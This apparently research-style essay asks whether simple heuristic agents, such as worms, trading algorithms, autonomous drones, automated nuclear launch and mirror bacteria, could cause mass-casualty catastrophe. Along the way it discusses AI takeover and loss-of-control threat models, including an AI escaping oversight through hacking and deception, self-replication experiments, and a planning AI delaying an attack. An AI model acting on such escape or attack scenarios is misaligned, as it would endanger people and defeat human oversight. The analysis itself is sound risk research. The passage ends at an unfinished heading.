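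In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would have the reverse of the usual handedness. According to *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024), a mirror bacterium would work just like the ordinary bacterium it was modelled on if its nutrients had either no handedness or reversed handedness. It would follow the same rules, such as "tumble less where there is more food", with the same negligible amount of computation. Any additional danger would arise because the defences of the organisms around it evolved against molecules of the usual handedness.

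The immune system identifies invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. Experiments show that mirror proteins are hard for the body to cut up for immune inspection and don't reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small injuries and the gut lining, and healthy immune systems remove them. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria would stay and multiply, and could do so in many species because they wouldn't need adaptations specific to each host. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them.

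If this is right, the usual limits on disease would be much weaker. Mirror bacteria could live in soil, water and many other species, so they wouldn't die out as people became scarce. Since people could catch them from the environment, a strain that killed quickly wouldn't necessarily spread less. Adamala and colleagues "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. McCarty and Moorhouse write in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that, according to the technical report accompanying the warning, the bacteria could drive vulnerable species extinct. Mirror antibiotics might protect some people, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems with them.

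The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington, however, says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and wouldn't survive well. Many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for it, and ordinary bacteria would grow faster on them. Adamala and colleagues agree that this is a disadvantage but think that freedom from predators might outweigh it.

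Ellington's objection is stronger against worldwide spread than against infection. In soil, a mirror bacterium would have to compete with billions of ordinary microbes, but blood and internal organs normally contain very few. Even a slow-growing bacterium could kill an animal that had no effective way to remove it. But to cause a catastrophe, it would also have to reach many people by surviving outdoors or passing from host to host, and there is no direct evidence that it could do either.

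*Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026) summarizes a September 2025 workshop at which experts still disagreed about the threat. Speakers said that significant evidence was missing. They did not know how quickly an immune system would respond, whether predators would adapt, or whether mirror organisms could survive in nature. Ellington himself suggested that an intermediate step towards a mirror organism might be a red line. The most direct test would be to create the organism, which the warning is meant to prevent, but researchers can study how immune systems react to individual mirror molecules.

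Adamala and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away, and Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that most experts estimate one to three decades. Governments and international bodies have already begun to act. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a scientific advisory board to the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high" in March 2026, and a UNESCO committee called for a worldwide moratorium. In July the United States prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. There is no binding global ban, and many of the new restrictions don't cover privately funded work.

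*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford et al., 2026) argues that prevention has to come first because there would be few reliable warning signs and the first successful experiment might already be impossible to contain. This caution is reasonable because the benefits of a living mirror bacterium are small and other methods can produce useful mirror molecules. But the risk that mirror bacteria would escape existing limits is still hypothetical, unlike the harm that plague, smallpox and the chytrid fungus have already done.

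### How far the analogy goes

It is unclear whether an artificial agent could do what plague and smallpox did, partly because evolution found those pathogens' rules through a search too large for any programmer to carry out. The Earth holds more than 10³⁰ bacteria at any time, and bacteria have been varying and competing for over three billion years.

But people who cause biological disasters usually don't have to search for a design, because they move or copy one that already exists. Whoever brought the brown tree snake to Guam, for example, moved an existing species. Making a mirror bacterium would take a great deal of laboratory work, but its makers would copy most of the design from an ordinary bacterium. Someone can also reuse a computer worm without repeating the work that went into it, as happened with Mirai.

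The famous disasters also make simple agents seem to succeed more often than they do. A rough rule among ecologists is that one in ten introduced species establishes itself and one in ten of those becomes a pest, although the rates for vertebrates seem to be considerably higher. Most introductions of a simple agent to a new place therefore fail. The danger comes from how many introductions people make and how hard it is to remove an agent once it has begun to spread.

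Some biological limits may not apply to artificial agents. A pathogen that kills people destroys its own hosts, but a program that spread through household devices could harm people while leaving the devices intact. It would face the trade-off between harm and spread only if it damaged the machines it ran on, as NotPetya did. Software can also cross an ocean in less than a second, while the chytrid fungus took decades to spread around the world.

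Artificial agents also lack some strengths of living organisms. Bacteria repair themselves, feed on common materials and vary without anyone's help. As Richards and colleagues point out, AI systems can't maintain themselves without people to supply their energy, chips and networks. A program that killed most of the population would soon lose the power stations and repair crews it relied on. This dependence is a serious obstacle to causing extinction, but a much smaller one to killing ten million people, because most of the survivors would still have electricity.

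## Simple agents in markets, infrastructure and weapons

A simple agent can do great harm without copying itself. Many simple agents can react to one another until a small disturbance becomes a large one, or a single agent can control something powerful, such as an arsenal of missiles.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, with no news to explain it. During the worst of the fall, the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). It regained nearly all of this over the next fifteen minutes. The crash temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value (UC Santa Cruz, 2016).

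The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It traces the crash to the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Bad economic news from Europe had already made traders nervous, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

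The program's only rule was to aim to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went. Volume is usually a reasonable guide to how much a market can absorb. Over the three previous days, traders exchanged an average of about 2.4 million contracts a day in 405 minutes of trading, or 5,900 a minute. At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and finished in two hours and 20 minutes. Instead, it sold about 35,000 in the first 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute.

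Volume was so high partly because of how other programs reacted. Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to trade many times a second and try to hold very little. *The Flash Crash*, another study of that name, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records of every E-mini trade to identify 16 such accounts. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they couldn't absorb an order to sell 75,000. They quickly sold what they had bought, often to one another. In 14 seconds just before the price hit bottom, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This reselling counted as volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

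A simplified model shows how strong this feedback could become. Suppose that *u* contracts would change hands each minute without the program, and that fast traders resell each contract it sells *k* times. If the program sells *s* contracts in one minute, it sells

0.09(*u* + (1 + *k*)*s*)

in the next. With no reselling, its sales settle at about 10% of *u*. With five resales per contract they settle at 20%, and with eight at 47%. Above about ten, they grow every minute until the order runs out. The real market was more complicated, because other people were also trading and the price affected what they did.

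The fall spread to ordinary shares through arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price differences between markets. They bought cheap E-minis and sold the shares in the index. Then, as the E-mini price kept dropping, the fast traders sold about 2,000 of their contracts. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds because further trades would have moved the price too far at once. People and programs could still place or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

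Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes. Their owners had placed orders to sell if the price dropped below a set level, and there were few buyers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40 p.m. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

### The dispute over the cause

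The fund's selling rule probably set off the crash, but it can't have caused it alone. The program had sold less than half of its contracts when the price reached its lowest point. It sold the other 40,000 even faster, in about the next six minutes, but buyers had returned and the price was rising.

Menkveld (2017) offers one explanation of why buyers were missing. Arbitrageurs normally buy in a large seller's market and resell in others. If they stop, the seller can reach only local buyers. Prices in different markets drifted apart before the worst of the fall, which suggests that arbitrage had weakened. INSEAD Knowledge adds that the fund sold most of its contracts after arbitrage broke down, when selling in a single market was most expensive. The timing fits this explanation well but doesn't prove that the breakdown caused the crash, and the abstract of the published study, *The Flash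 Crash*, calls the evidence only "suggestive".

The fast traders seem to have behaved as usual during the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the traders' holdings with price changes second by second and found the same relationship as on the three days before. In a 2014 version of their paper, they concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. The traders' rules worked on ordinary days because somebody else was usually willing to hold the contracts for longer.

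In 2015 the police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader who worked from his house. American authorities accused him of spoofing, or misleading other traders by placing large orders without intending to complete them. The CFTC alleged in its complaint, quoted in Nautilus, that he had "directly contributed" to the crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined the trading at millisecond resolution and thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders had caused the crash. Like the regulators' staff, they attributed it to market conditions combined with the fund's order. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, but his plea didn't establish how much he had affected prices that afternoon.

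Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit" for the flash crash, which is the most plausible reading. The same 9% rule would have caused little trouble on a calm day, so most of the harm came from the other programs and the shortage of buyers. The harm was also far below a catastrophe. The lost value was a tenth of the $10 trillion loss that Bostrom and Cirkovic would count as one, and almost all of it came back within the hour.

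### Knight Capital

A trading program can also do great damage without a chain of reactions. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 SEC order, Knight had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. The eighth still held a program the firm had stopped using years earlier, and a signal intended for the new software activated it.

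The old program was designed to split a customer's order into smaller ones and keep sending them until the full order was complete. But Knight had since moved the code that counted completed trades, so the program never received the signal to stop. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. When staff later tried to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, so those servers started running the old program too.

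The faulty rule caused a larger share of the harm at Knight than in the flash crash. The exchanges worked normally, and the loss didn't require a malfunction in any other firm's program. But the size of the loss depended on the money and market access that Knight had given its program. The loss ruined the firm, which needed an emergency rescue and merged with a competitor the next year, but the rest of the financial system kept operating.

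### Systems with too little slack

Electricity grids also depend on many devices that follow simple rules. For example, generators disconnect when the voltage gets too high, to avoid damage. On 28 April 2025, high voltage in Spain caused some generators to disconnect, which raised the voltage further and caused more to disconnect. Within about a minute and a half, most of mainland Spain and Portugal had no power. The protective devices together made the blackout worse, but they prevented damage to the generators. Because most of the equipment was intact, operators had restored nearly all of the supply by the next morning.

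Such a system can seem healthy until it collapses. Suppose ten power lines share a load equally, and a safety device cuts off any line that carries more than 100 units. If each line carries 80 units and one fails, the other nine carry about 89 each. If a second fails, the remaining eight carry exactly 100 each and stay on. But if each line starts with 92 units, a single failure puts about 102 on each of the other nine, and all of them shut down. Until a line fails, the grid supplies its customers in both cases, even though it has almost no slack in the second.

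In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) applies similar reasoning to civilization as a whole. Most accounts of existential risk from AI describe a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh proposes that AI could also cause an existential catastrophe through accumulative risk, in which a long series of less severe disruptions weakens society until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

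On her account, this requires three things. Local harms have to add up and strengthen one another. Important systems have to be connected, though they don't all have to depend on the same AI. And the effects have to travel in several directions. For example, a failing economy weakens politics, and political trouble further damages the economy.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2035. AI-generated fakes and mass surveillance have destroyed trust in institutions. Criminals have taken over insecure household devices, and trading programs have made markets unstable. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments can't cooperate because nobody trusts them, and regional conflicts become larger wars.

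The scenario gives little support to the idea that a small shock could end civilization, because its final shock is an attack on three continents' power grids, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. Much of the earlier damage comes from advanced AI, including systems that help design pathogens. The hijacked household devices and the trading programs are the parts of the scenario that cheap heuristic agents could most easily supply.

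Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its ability to recover. She replies that today's world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic does show that a local problem can become global. But most economies were growing again within about a year, even though millions of people died, so it is poor evidence that a global disruption would be permanent.

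Another objection is that nobody can track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity makes her account more realistic. It also makes the account hard to test, because she gives no measure of resilience or threshold at which collapse would begin. She accepts that the account needs support from computer simulations. A simulation would have to include repair as well as damage, since disruptions accumulate only if they arrive faster than people recover from them. After the flash crash, for instance, regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares.

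AI agents may make such chains of reactions more likely, because many of them use the same few language models and so tend to make the same mistakes. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studied 177,436 tools that let AI agents interact with other software. Tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse information, grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, though downloads don't show how often agents used the tools. The paper describes how agents withdrawing money at the same time could cause a bank run, but calls such risks "mostly theoretical".

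### Automated launch

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which a very simple rule could cause a catastrophe. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and a large nuclear war would kill tens of millions of people. A device connected to those weapons could start such a war with almost no computation.

The Soviet Union came close to building such a device in the 1980s, when it introduced Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. According to former Soviet officers, it depended on three yes/no questions: whether the leadership had switched the system on, whether sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and whether the system had lost contact with the military command. If all three answers were yes, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could send up rockets that would transmit launch orders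 to the surviving missiles.

This takes about as much computation as the rule for sorting heart attack patients, which also uses at most three questions. The Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter but reportedly decided to keep people in the bunker. A Russian commander said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

The main danger of an automatic version would be a false alarm, and warning systems have produced several. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers at the American air defence headquarters, which showed a large Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty chip that cost less than a dollar caused another false alarm. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

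In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. It had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the flames of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new. He was also using a heuristic, but it relied on information that the warning system didn't use.

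Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system gives five convincing false alarms in its lifetime, and that officers have a 5% chance of wrongly believing each one. The chance of at least one mistaken launch is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A system that launched automatically at every convincing alarm would start a war at the first false alarm. Requiring several signs of attack makes mistakes rarer, but only if the signs don't share a cause. For example, a large accidental explosion near the command centre could both set off some of Perimeter's sensors and cut communications.

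If a rule with three yes/no conditions started a nuclear war, almost all of the harm would come from the arsenal, because the rule would only determine when the weapons were used. A coin toss connected to the same weapons would be just as destructive. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement matters, but many people wouldn't call such a simple rule AI.

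### Drones as weapons of mass destruction

A nuclear arsenal is extremely expensive, but some researchers think that cheap drones could kill on a similar scale. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued this since at least 2017, when he helped produce *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones murder students and politicians. His argument starts from the fact that killing many people with ordinary weapons takes many people. A million rifles, for example, need roughly a million soldiers to fire them.

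Each autonomous weapon would find and attack its target without an operator, so a small group could launch as many as it could afford. Russell says that a drone the size of a tin of shoe polish could carry a few grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range, and that a shipping container could hold a million of them. He therefore considers them weapons of mass destruction, even though each one kills only one person. Such drones would leave buildings standing, and the attackers could choose victims by age, sex or uniform.

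Whether this is feasible depends on how many drones the attackers would need. The table gives the number needed to kill ten million people, assuming each drone costs $600, about what Ukraine pays for a small attack drone.

| Deaths per 100 drones | Drones needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 million | $12 billion |
| 10 | 100 million | $60 billion |
| 1 | 1 billion | $600 billion |

A large state could afford the first two rows, but a terrorist group couldn't afford any of the rows. Smaller, mass-produced drones might be much cheaper, as Russell expects. The success rate matters as much as price, and it would probably fall during an attack because people would go indoors once they knew.

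The defence analyst Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, published the best-known reply to the film in December 2017. He agreed that terrorists could attack people with drones but disputed that such attacks could reach the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. He argued that armies already had ways to jam, shoot down or trap small drones, and that even chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. The film also shows larger drones blasting holes in walls to let the small ones in, and Scharre proposed further layers of defence against this.

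Scharre also doubted that governments would mass-produce such weapons to kill civilians, that governments would fail to keep the weapons from terrorists, or that terrorists could organize an attack with thousands of them. The drones' weight would also make an attack harder to organize. A drone that carries only a few grams of explosive has a small battery and can't fly far, so the attackers would have to bring it close to its victims. Bigger drones fly farther and can break through windows, but fewer fit in a container.

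Russell and three colleagues replied in 2018 that existing defences were much less effective than Scharre suggested, especially against large numbers of drones. They pointed out that companies were already developing and selling weapons with some of these abilities. Neither side had much evidence then about how cheap drones would perform in a long war.

### What drones did in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has since shown that price and production are not serious obstacles for a state. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025 for roughly $2.6 billion, just under $600 each. Ukrainian officials attributed about 70% of casualties on both sides to drones that year. At this rate, Ukraine would need more than four years to make the 20 million drones in the table's first row.

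Most of these drones had a human pilot, who saw through the drone's camera and steered by radio or a long optical fibre. But many began to carry software that could finish an attack without the pilot. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software steers to keep it in the middle of the picture. Braitenberg's cart does something similar with a lamp, although following a moving vehicle in video takes far more computation than comparing two light sensors.

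Such software made drones much more effective because jamming usually cuts the radio link near the target. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in March 2025 that it raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These are wartime estimates, and both the makers and the users of the software had reasons to exaggerate. In July 2025, Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under an American contract worth about $50 million, or about $1,500 per kit. That is more than a basic drone costs, though simpler kits are much cheaper.

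Russell's argument requires drones that also choose their targets, and there was much less evidence of these. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for targets by itself using a small commercial Nvidia computer. Nobody has shown publicly how often it found the right ones. Software that detects people is widely available, so an attacker who didn't care who died would have an easier task than an army that has to spare its own soldiers.

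Defences improved as well. Both armies hung nets over important roads, much as Scharre had suggested, and used small drones to ram other drones. On 7 September 2025, Russia launched about 810 long-range drones at Ukraine in one night. Ukraine's air force said it had stopped 747 of them. Many drones of this type fly to preset coordinates, and usual estimates of their price range from $20,000 to $50,000 each. The attack killed at least four people, which shows that launching hundreds of drones does not necessarily kill hundreds of people. However, its targets included buildings and infrastructure, so the death toll does not measure what drones sent to hunt people could do.

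UN human rights monitors counted 395 civilians killed by short-range drones from February 2022 to April 2025. Pilots aimed most short-range drones at soldiers, and most civilians lived too far from the front for the drones to reach them. An attacker could overcome the limited range by first moving the drones close to their targets. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine, with 117 small drones it had hidden in trucks. The drones damaged or destroyed bombers worth far more than the drones were. But the operation took about 18 months to prepare, and each drone had its own pilot.

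The onboard rule would contribute more to a massacre by drones than to an automated nuclear launch, because without it the attackers would need at least one pilot for every few drones. But they would still have to build 20 million drones, fit them with explosives and bring them within range of their victims. In Ukraine, that work took factories, supply lines and a large number of people.

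## Whether a catastrophe needs a capable planner

A drone that steers itself still needs people to plan the attack it takes part in. The main dispute about cheap heuristic agents is whether a catastrophe always needs a capable planner, human or artificial. The argument that it doesn't has four premises:

1. Some harmful tasks take little computation.
2. Agents that do these tasks can become very numerous or control powerful systems.
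3. Catastrophic harm can result without an overall plan.
4. Defenders may fail to change the environment in time.

If all four premises are true, cheap heuristic agents could cause a catastrophe. No single source makes the whole argument, so combining the premises is an inference. The conclusion is only that such a catastrophe could happen, so someone can accept it and still think one very unlikely.

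The conclusion follows only if a single agent satisfies all the premises. Slammer reached nearly every vulnerable machine, and an automatic launch system could kill tens of millions of people, but it doesn't follow that any one agent could do both. The table applies the premises to several agents.

| Agent | Little computation? | Numerous or powerful? | Ten million deaths without a plan? | Too fast for defenders? |
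|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | Yes | Numerous | No | Yes, for about ten minutes |
| Worm that carries a small language model | Borderline | Perhaps numerous | No known way | Probably not |
| Trading programs | Usually | Control large sums | No | Yes, for minutes |
| Drones that choose their own targets | More than the others, less than a large model | Numerous only with a state's factories | No, people would plan the attack | Unclear |
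| Automatic nuclear launch | Yes | Controls an arsenal | Yes | Yes |
| Plague and smallpox | Yes | Numerous | Yes | Yes, before modern medicine |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Numerous if they can survive outdoors | Possibly | Possibly |

Only the natural pathogens and the automatic launch system clearly meet every condition. Nobody built the pathogens, and no country is known to have left the decision to launch entirely to a machine.

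### The premises against the evidence

There is strong evidence that some harmful tasks, such as following a target, copying a program or triggering a launch, take very little computation. Kirsh's objection limits this premise but doesn't refute it, because it concerns other tasks, such as choosing a long series of dependent steps. Damage is also often easier to do than to repair, because a machine has only a few working states but can be broken in a great many ways. A crude rule therefore has a good chance of breaking it.

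The usual argument about advanced AI has a similar premise about numbers and power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review reasons to think that AI systems with goals might seek power and get it. One reason is that such systems may be far more capable than people. Another is "supernumerosity", which means there could soon be a great many of them because software is so easy to copy. People might also hand over power voluntarily, for example by giving AI control of military drones.

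Bales and colleagues consider numerous capable AIs, which would have to cooperate to seize power. The copies of a simple worm can't cooperate in that way, but the damage they do adds up without cooperation. People can also hand power to a very simple system, and may be more willing to do so because they think they understand it.

The premise about numbers and power is the weakest of the four for a catastrophe that kills ten million people. The artificial agents that have become numerous control little that can kill, and people have mostly kept simple agents from controlling weapons. A worm on two million TV boxes would be no closer to launching a missile if it infected two million more. To kill ten million people, it would have to reach something like the controls of the electricity or water supply and keep them disabled over a wide area for a long time, which no worm has done.

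Without a capable planner, a catastrophe requires somebody to connect a simple rule to a deadly system or build deadly machines in huge numbers. This obstacle depends on people's choices rather than on technical limits, so it could disappear quickly.

Catastrophic harm can occur without an overall plan, as it did in the Black Death. In a catastrophe involving artificial agents, however, a person may be the capable planner. That person could choose the targets, hide the operation and decide when to expand it, while a machine that had no goals of its own and needed no ability to plan did the work.

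Accidents are a clearer case of unplanned catastrophe. If a false alarm set off an automatic launch system, nobody would have planned the resulting war, even though many people had planned the weapons, the sensors and the launch rule.

The premise that defenders may fail to act in time is easy to accept because it requires only that failure is possible. How likely they are to fail depends on how much time they have. Suppose the total number of deaths doubles every three days and defenders recognize the danger after 1,000 deaths. They then have about 40 days, or 13.3 doublings, before the total reaches ten million. If the total doubles every three hours, they have about 40 hours. Once a launch system has fired its missiles, defenders have no time to change anything, so they have to act before the alarm.

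### The minimum viable thing

People who prepare for a street fight tend to worry about knives, although an attacker is more likely to pick up a rock or a bottle. *Consider the humble rock*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this with how people in AI safety think about risk. It makes the same point about poisons, since people think of cyanide but are far more likely to be poisoned by an ordinary painkiller. In both cases, according to the essay, the danger comes from the "minimum viable thing", which is just harmful enough and much more common.

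The essay concludes that a clumsy process is more likely to wipe out humanity than a superintelligence with a long-term plan. That process would need enough power to kill a large share of humanity, but it wouldn't have to do anything impressive afterwards. A system could start a nuclear incident or cause the release of a biological weapon without being able to preserve itself, keep its goals stable or run the world once people were gone.

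The essay gives a good reason to study less capable systems, but its comparison with rocks doesn't show that they are more dangerous than capable ones. The number of people a weapon kills depends on how often it is used and how likely each use is to kill. If attackers use rocks in 20 of every 100 fights and knives in two, knives still kill more people when a knife is more than ten times as likely to kill. People can count injuries from rocks and knives, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes.

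The least capable system that could cause a catastrophe may also need a lot of computation. The essay's examples include systems that are highly competent in familiar conditions and fail in unfamiliar ones. A model that can design a pathogen might fall well short of superintelligence and still need a data centre. The essay therefore gives stronger support to the claim that a catastrophe doesn't require superintelligence than to the claim that it requires almost no computation.

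A similar argument starts from human evolution. Humans may be close to the least intelligent creatures that could have built a technological civilization, because the first species to cross the threshold did not need to be far above it. By the same reasoning, the first AI able to cause a catastrophe would be barely capable of it, and might act before anyone built a superintelligence.

This depends on gradual progress. Evolution proceeds in small steps, but developers often multiply the computing power they use from one model to the next, so the first model above the threshold could be well above it. An AI that could improve itself might also cross the threshold quickly. If it could plan, it might delay an attack with a 99% chance of success today because another week of improvement would make success almost certain. A simple agent acts when its conditions are met and can't wait for a better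 moment unless its rules happen to make it wait. This makes an early attack more likely but also gives defenders a chance to see a weak version first.

The essay also argues that people see no alien civilizations, and no superintelligences that might have replaced them and spread between the stars, so if AI commonly destroys civilizations, it may do so in ways that destroy the AI too. This is weak evidence, because civilizations may be rare and a fast-moving superintelligence would be hard to see long before it arrived. One that set out from 1,000 light years away at 99% of the speed of light would arrive only about ten years after the light from its departure.

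### Wood's five conditions

Wood (2023), in *What are the minimum conditions for software global catastrophe?*, tries to remove everything inessential from the argument about AI risk. He writes about "software" rather than "AI" because nobody denies that software exists or that it can do harm when it has bugs or someone hacks it. The software doesn't have to be conscious, understand language in the way people do or improve itself rapidly. He proposes that a catastrophe requires a system that:

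1. can influence the real world, directly or through people;
2. has access to physical mechanisms that can seriously harm people;
3. works in ways that people may fail to understand or anticipate;
4. can anticipate what people might do and carry out countermeasures;
5. acts quickly or stealthily enough to do catastrophic damage before anyone can switch it off or change it.

A cheap heuristic agent can satisfy most of these conditions. It can be hard to predict, as the interacting programs in the flash crash were, but it usually can't predict what people will do. Wood lists four ways to dismiss the risk, and one is to show that the software can't develop a theory of mind, meaning an understanding of what people think and intend. A worm with fixed code has no theory of mind, so by that test it would be safe.

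A catastrophe probably doesn't require the ability to anticipate people. An agent that does its damage within minutes doesn't need to predict what people will do next week. A reader commenting below the post also objects that an AI might start fifty plans at once, and people might be unable to stop one or two of them. If defenders have an independent 95% chance of stopping each plan, they will fail to stop at least one of the fifty 92% of the time. The reader imagines a highly capable AI, but a varied population of simple agents could produce the same effect.

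Wood illustrates software's effect on the world with two computer worms, WannaCry and Stuxnet. Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility by making them spin too fast. Neither worm could work out new ways to counter what people did. These examples show that software can do physical harm without anticipating people, but neither worm came close to causing a global catastrophe, so they don't show that such software could do harm on that scale.

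### Whether danger grows with computing power

The main argument that a catastrophe needs a capable planner is that dangerous plans are hard to make. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that more dangerous plans require more computing power, so existential risk rises as developers put more of it into AI agents. They expect a loss of control to become both more likely and more severe. An AI needs skills such as hacking and deception to escape human control, and others, such as designing biological weapons or controlling robots, to do great damage afterwards.

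Suggested ways to make an AI agent safer include limiting its knowledge to one field, restricting the actions it can take, and making it unable to plan far ahead. A cheap heuristic agent usually has narrow abilities and plans little or not at all, so it already has two of these safeguards.

This argument is convincing for AI systems that have to work out for themselves how to gain power. The replication experiments support it, since more capable models were generally better at copying themselves and breaking into other computers. But a risk that rises with computing power may still be well above zero when computing power is low. And a worm can carry out a long plan with little computing power if its author worked out the steps in advance.

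Bengio and colleagues also say that an agent's ability to achieve its goals depends on both its intelligence and its "affordances", the range of actions open to it. Someone who is fully conscious but completely paralysed can be very intelligent and yet do nothing. A launch rule, by contrast, has almost no intelligence but enormous affordances. Making such an agent less intelligent would hardly change the danger, so the safeguard that matters is restricting what it can do.

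Some writers compare what a superintelligence might do to people with what an invasive species does to native ones, because an invader can outcompete native species and take over their place in the environment, whereas a predator depends on its prey. But an invader's advantage doesn't have to be intelligence, as the brown tree snake's success on Guam shows.

The disagreement is partly about which kind of disaster counts. Bengio and colleagues describe a loss of control as an AI freeing itself from people who are trying to direct it. A worm with fixed code doesn't have to free itself, because its author may have no way to control it after releasing it.

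### A theorem about competence

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the most exact version of the claim that danger comes from ability, in the form of a theorem. In the paper, a designer can't describe every preference exactly and so gives an agent a proxy, an approximate score for each possible outcome. The paper calls this objective consequentialist because it scores outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

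In their model, a policy is a complete rule for acting, and an environment gives the probability of each outcome under each policy. Each outcome has a true value to the designer between −1 and 1. The theorem uses five quantities:

- *V* is the highest expected true value of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the designer's preferences. An untrained robot that falls over and lies still follows such a policy.
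- *U* is the expected true value when an agent knows the environment and maximizes the best proxy that someone could choose without that information. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal is an example.
- *s* is the standard deviation of the true value in that second case.
- *T* is the safety threshold, which lies between *U* + *s*/2 and *V*. Expected performance below *T* counts as catastrophic.
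- *a* measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, and average this over the possible environments. The upper limit of these averages is *a*.

The theorem assumes the following:

- There are countably many outcomes, policies and environments.
- The designer fixes the proxy in advance. Once the true values are given, the proxy contains no further information about the environment.
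- The agent knows the environment and follows a policy with the highest expected proxy score. Such a policy exists, the proxy ranks the outcomes from the top down, and the agent breaks ties first by the outcomes that policies produce.
- The true values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same probability distribution. They are also independent of which probability distributions over outcomes the agent can bring about.
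- *U* is not negative.

If the agent's expected true value is at least *T*, the proxy must contain at least

*D*/*a*

bits of information about the true values, where, writing *e* for *U* + *s*/2,

*D* = *T* log₂(*T*/*e*) + (1 − *T*) log₂((1 − *T*)/(1 − *e*)).

*D* grows as good outcomes become rarer, and dividing by *a* makes the information requirement larger when the agent can seldom bring about any particular outcome. If a proxy contains less information than required, a fully capable agent that follows it will cause a catastrophe.

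For example, if *T* is 0.5, *e* is 0.01 and *a* is one in a million, then *D* is about 2.33 bits. A safe proxy therefore needs at least 2.33 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is much less than many photographs take up. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. They suggest that specifying one outcome for an agent that manages software might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But *D* depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. It reaches terabytes only if good outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

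The most questionable assumption Marklund and colleagues make is that the values of outcomes are independent, because an agent that learns that one outcome is bad then learns nothing about a nearly identical one. A second theorem relaxes this by letting outcomes within a group share a value, but the groups' values are still independent. They acknowledge this limitation and leave other forms of generalization to later work.

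### Whether the theorem covers simple agents

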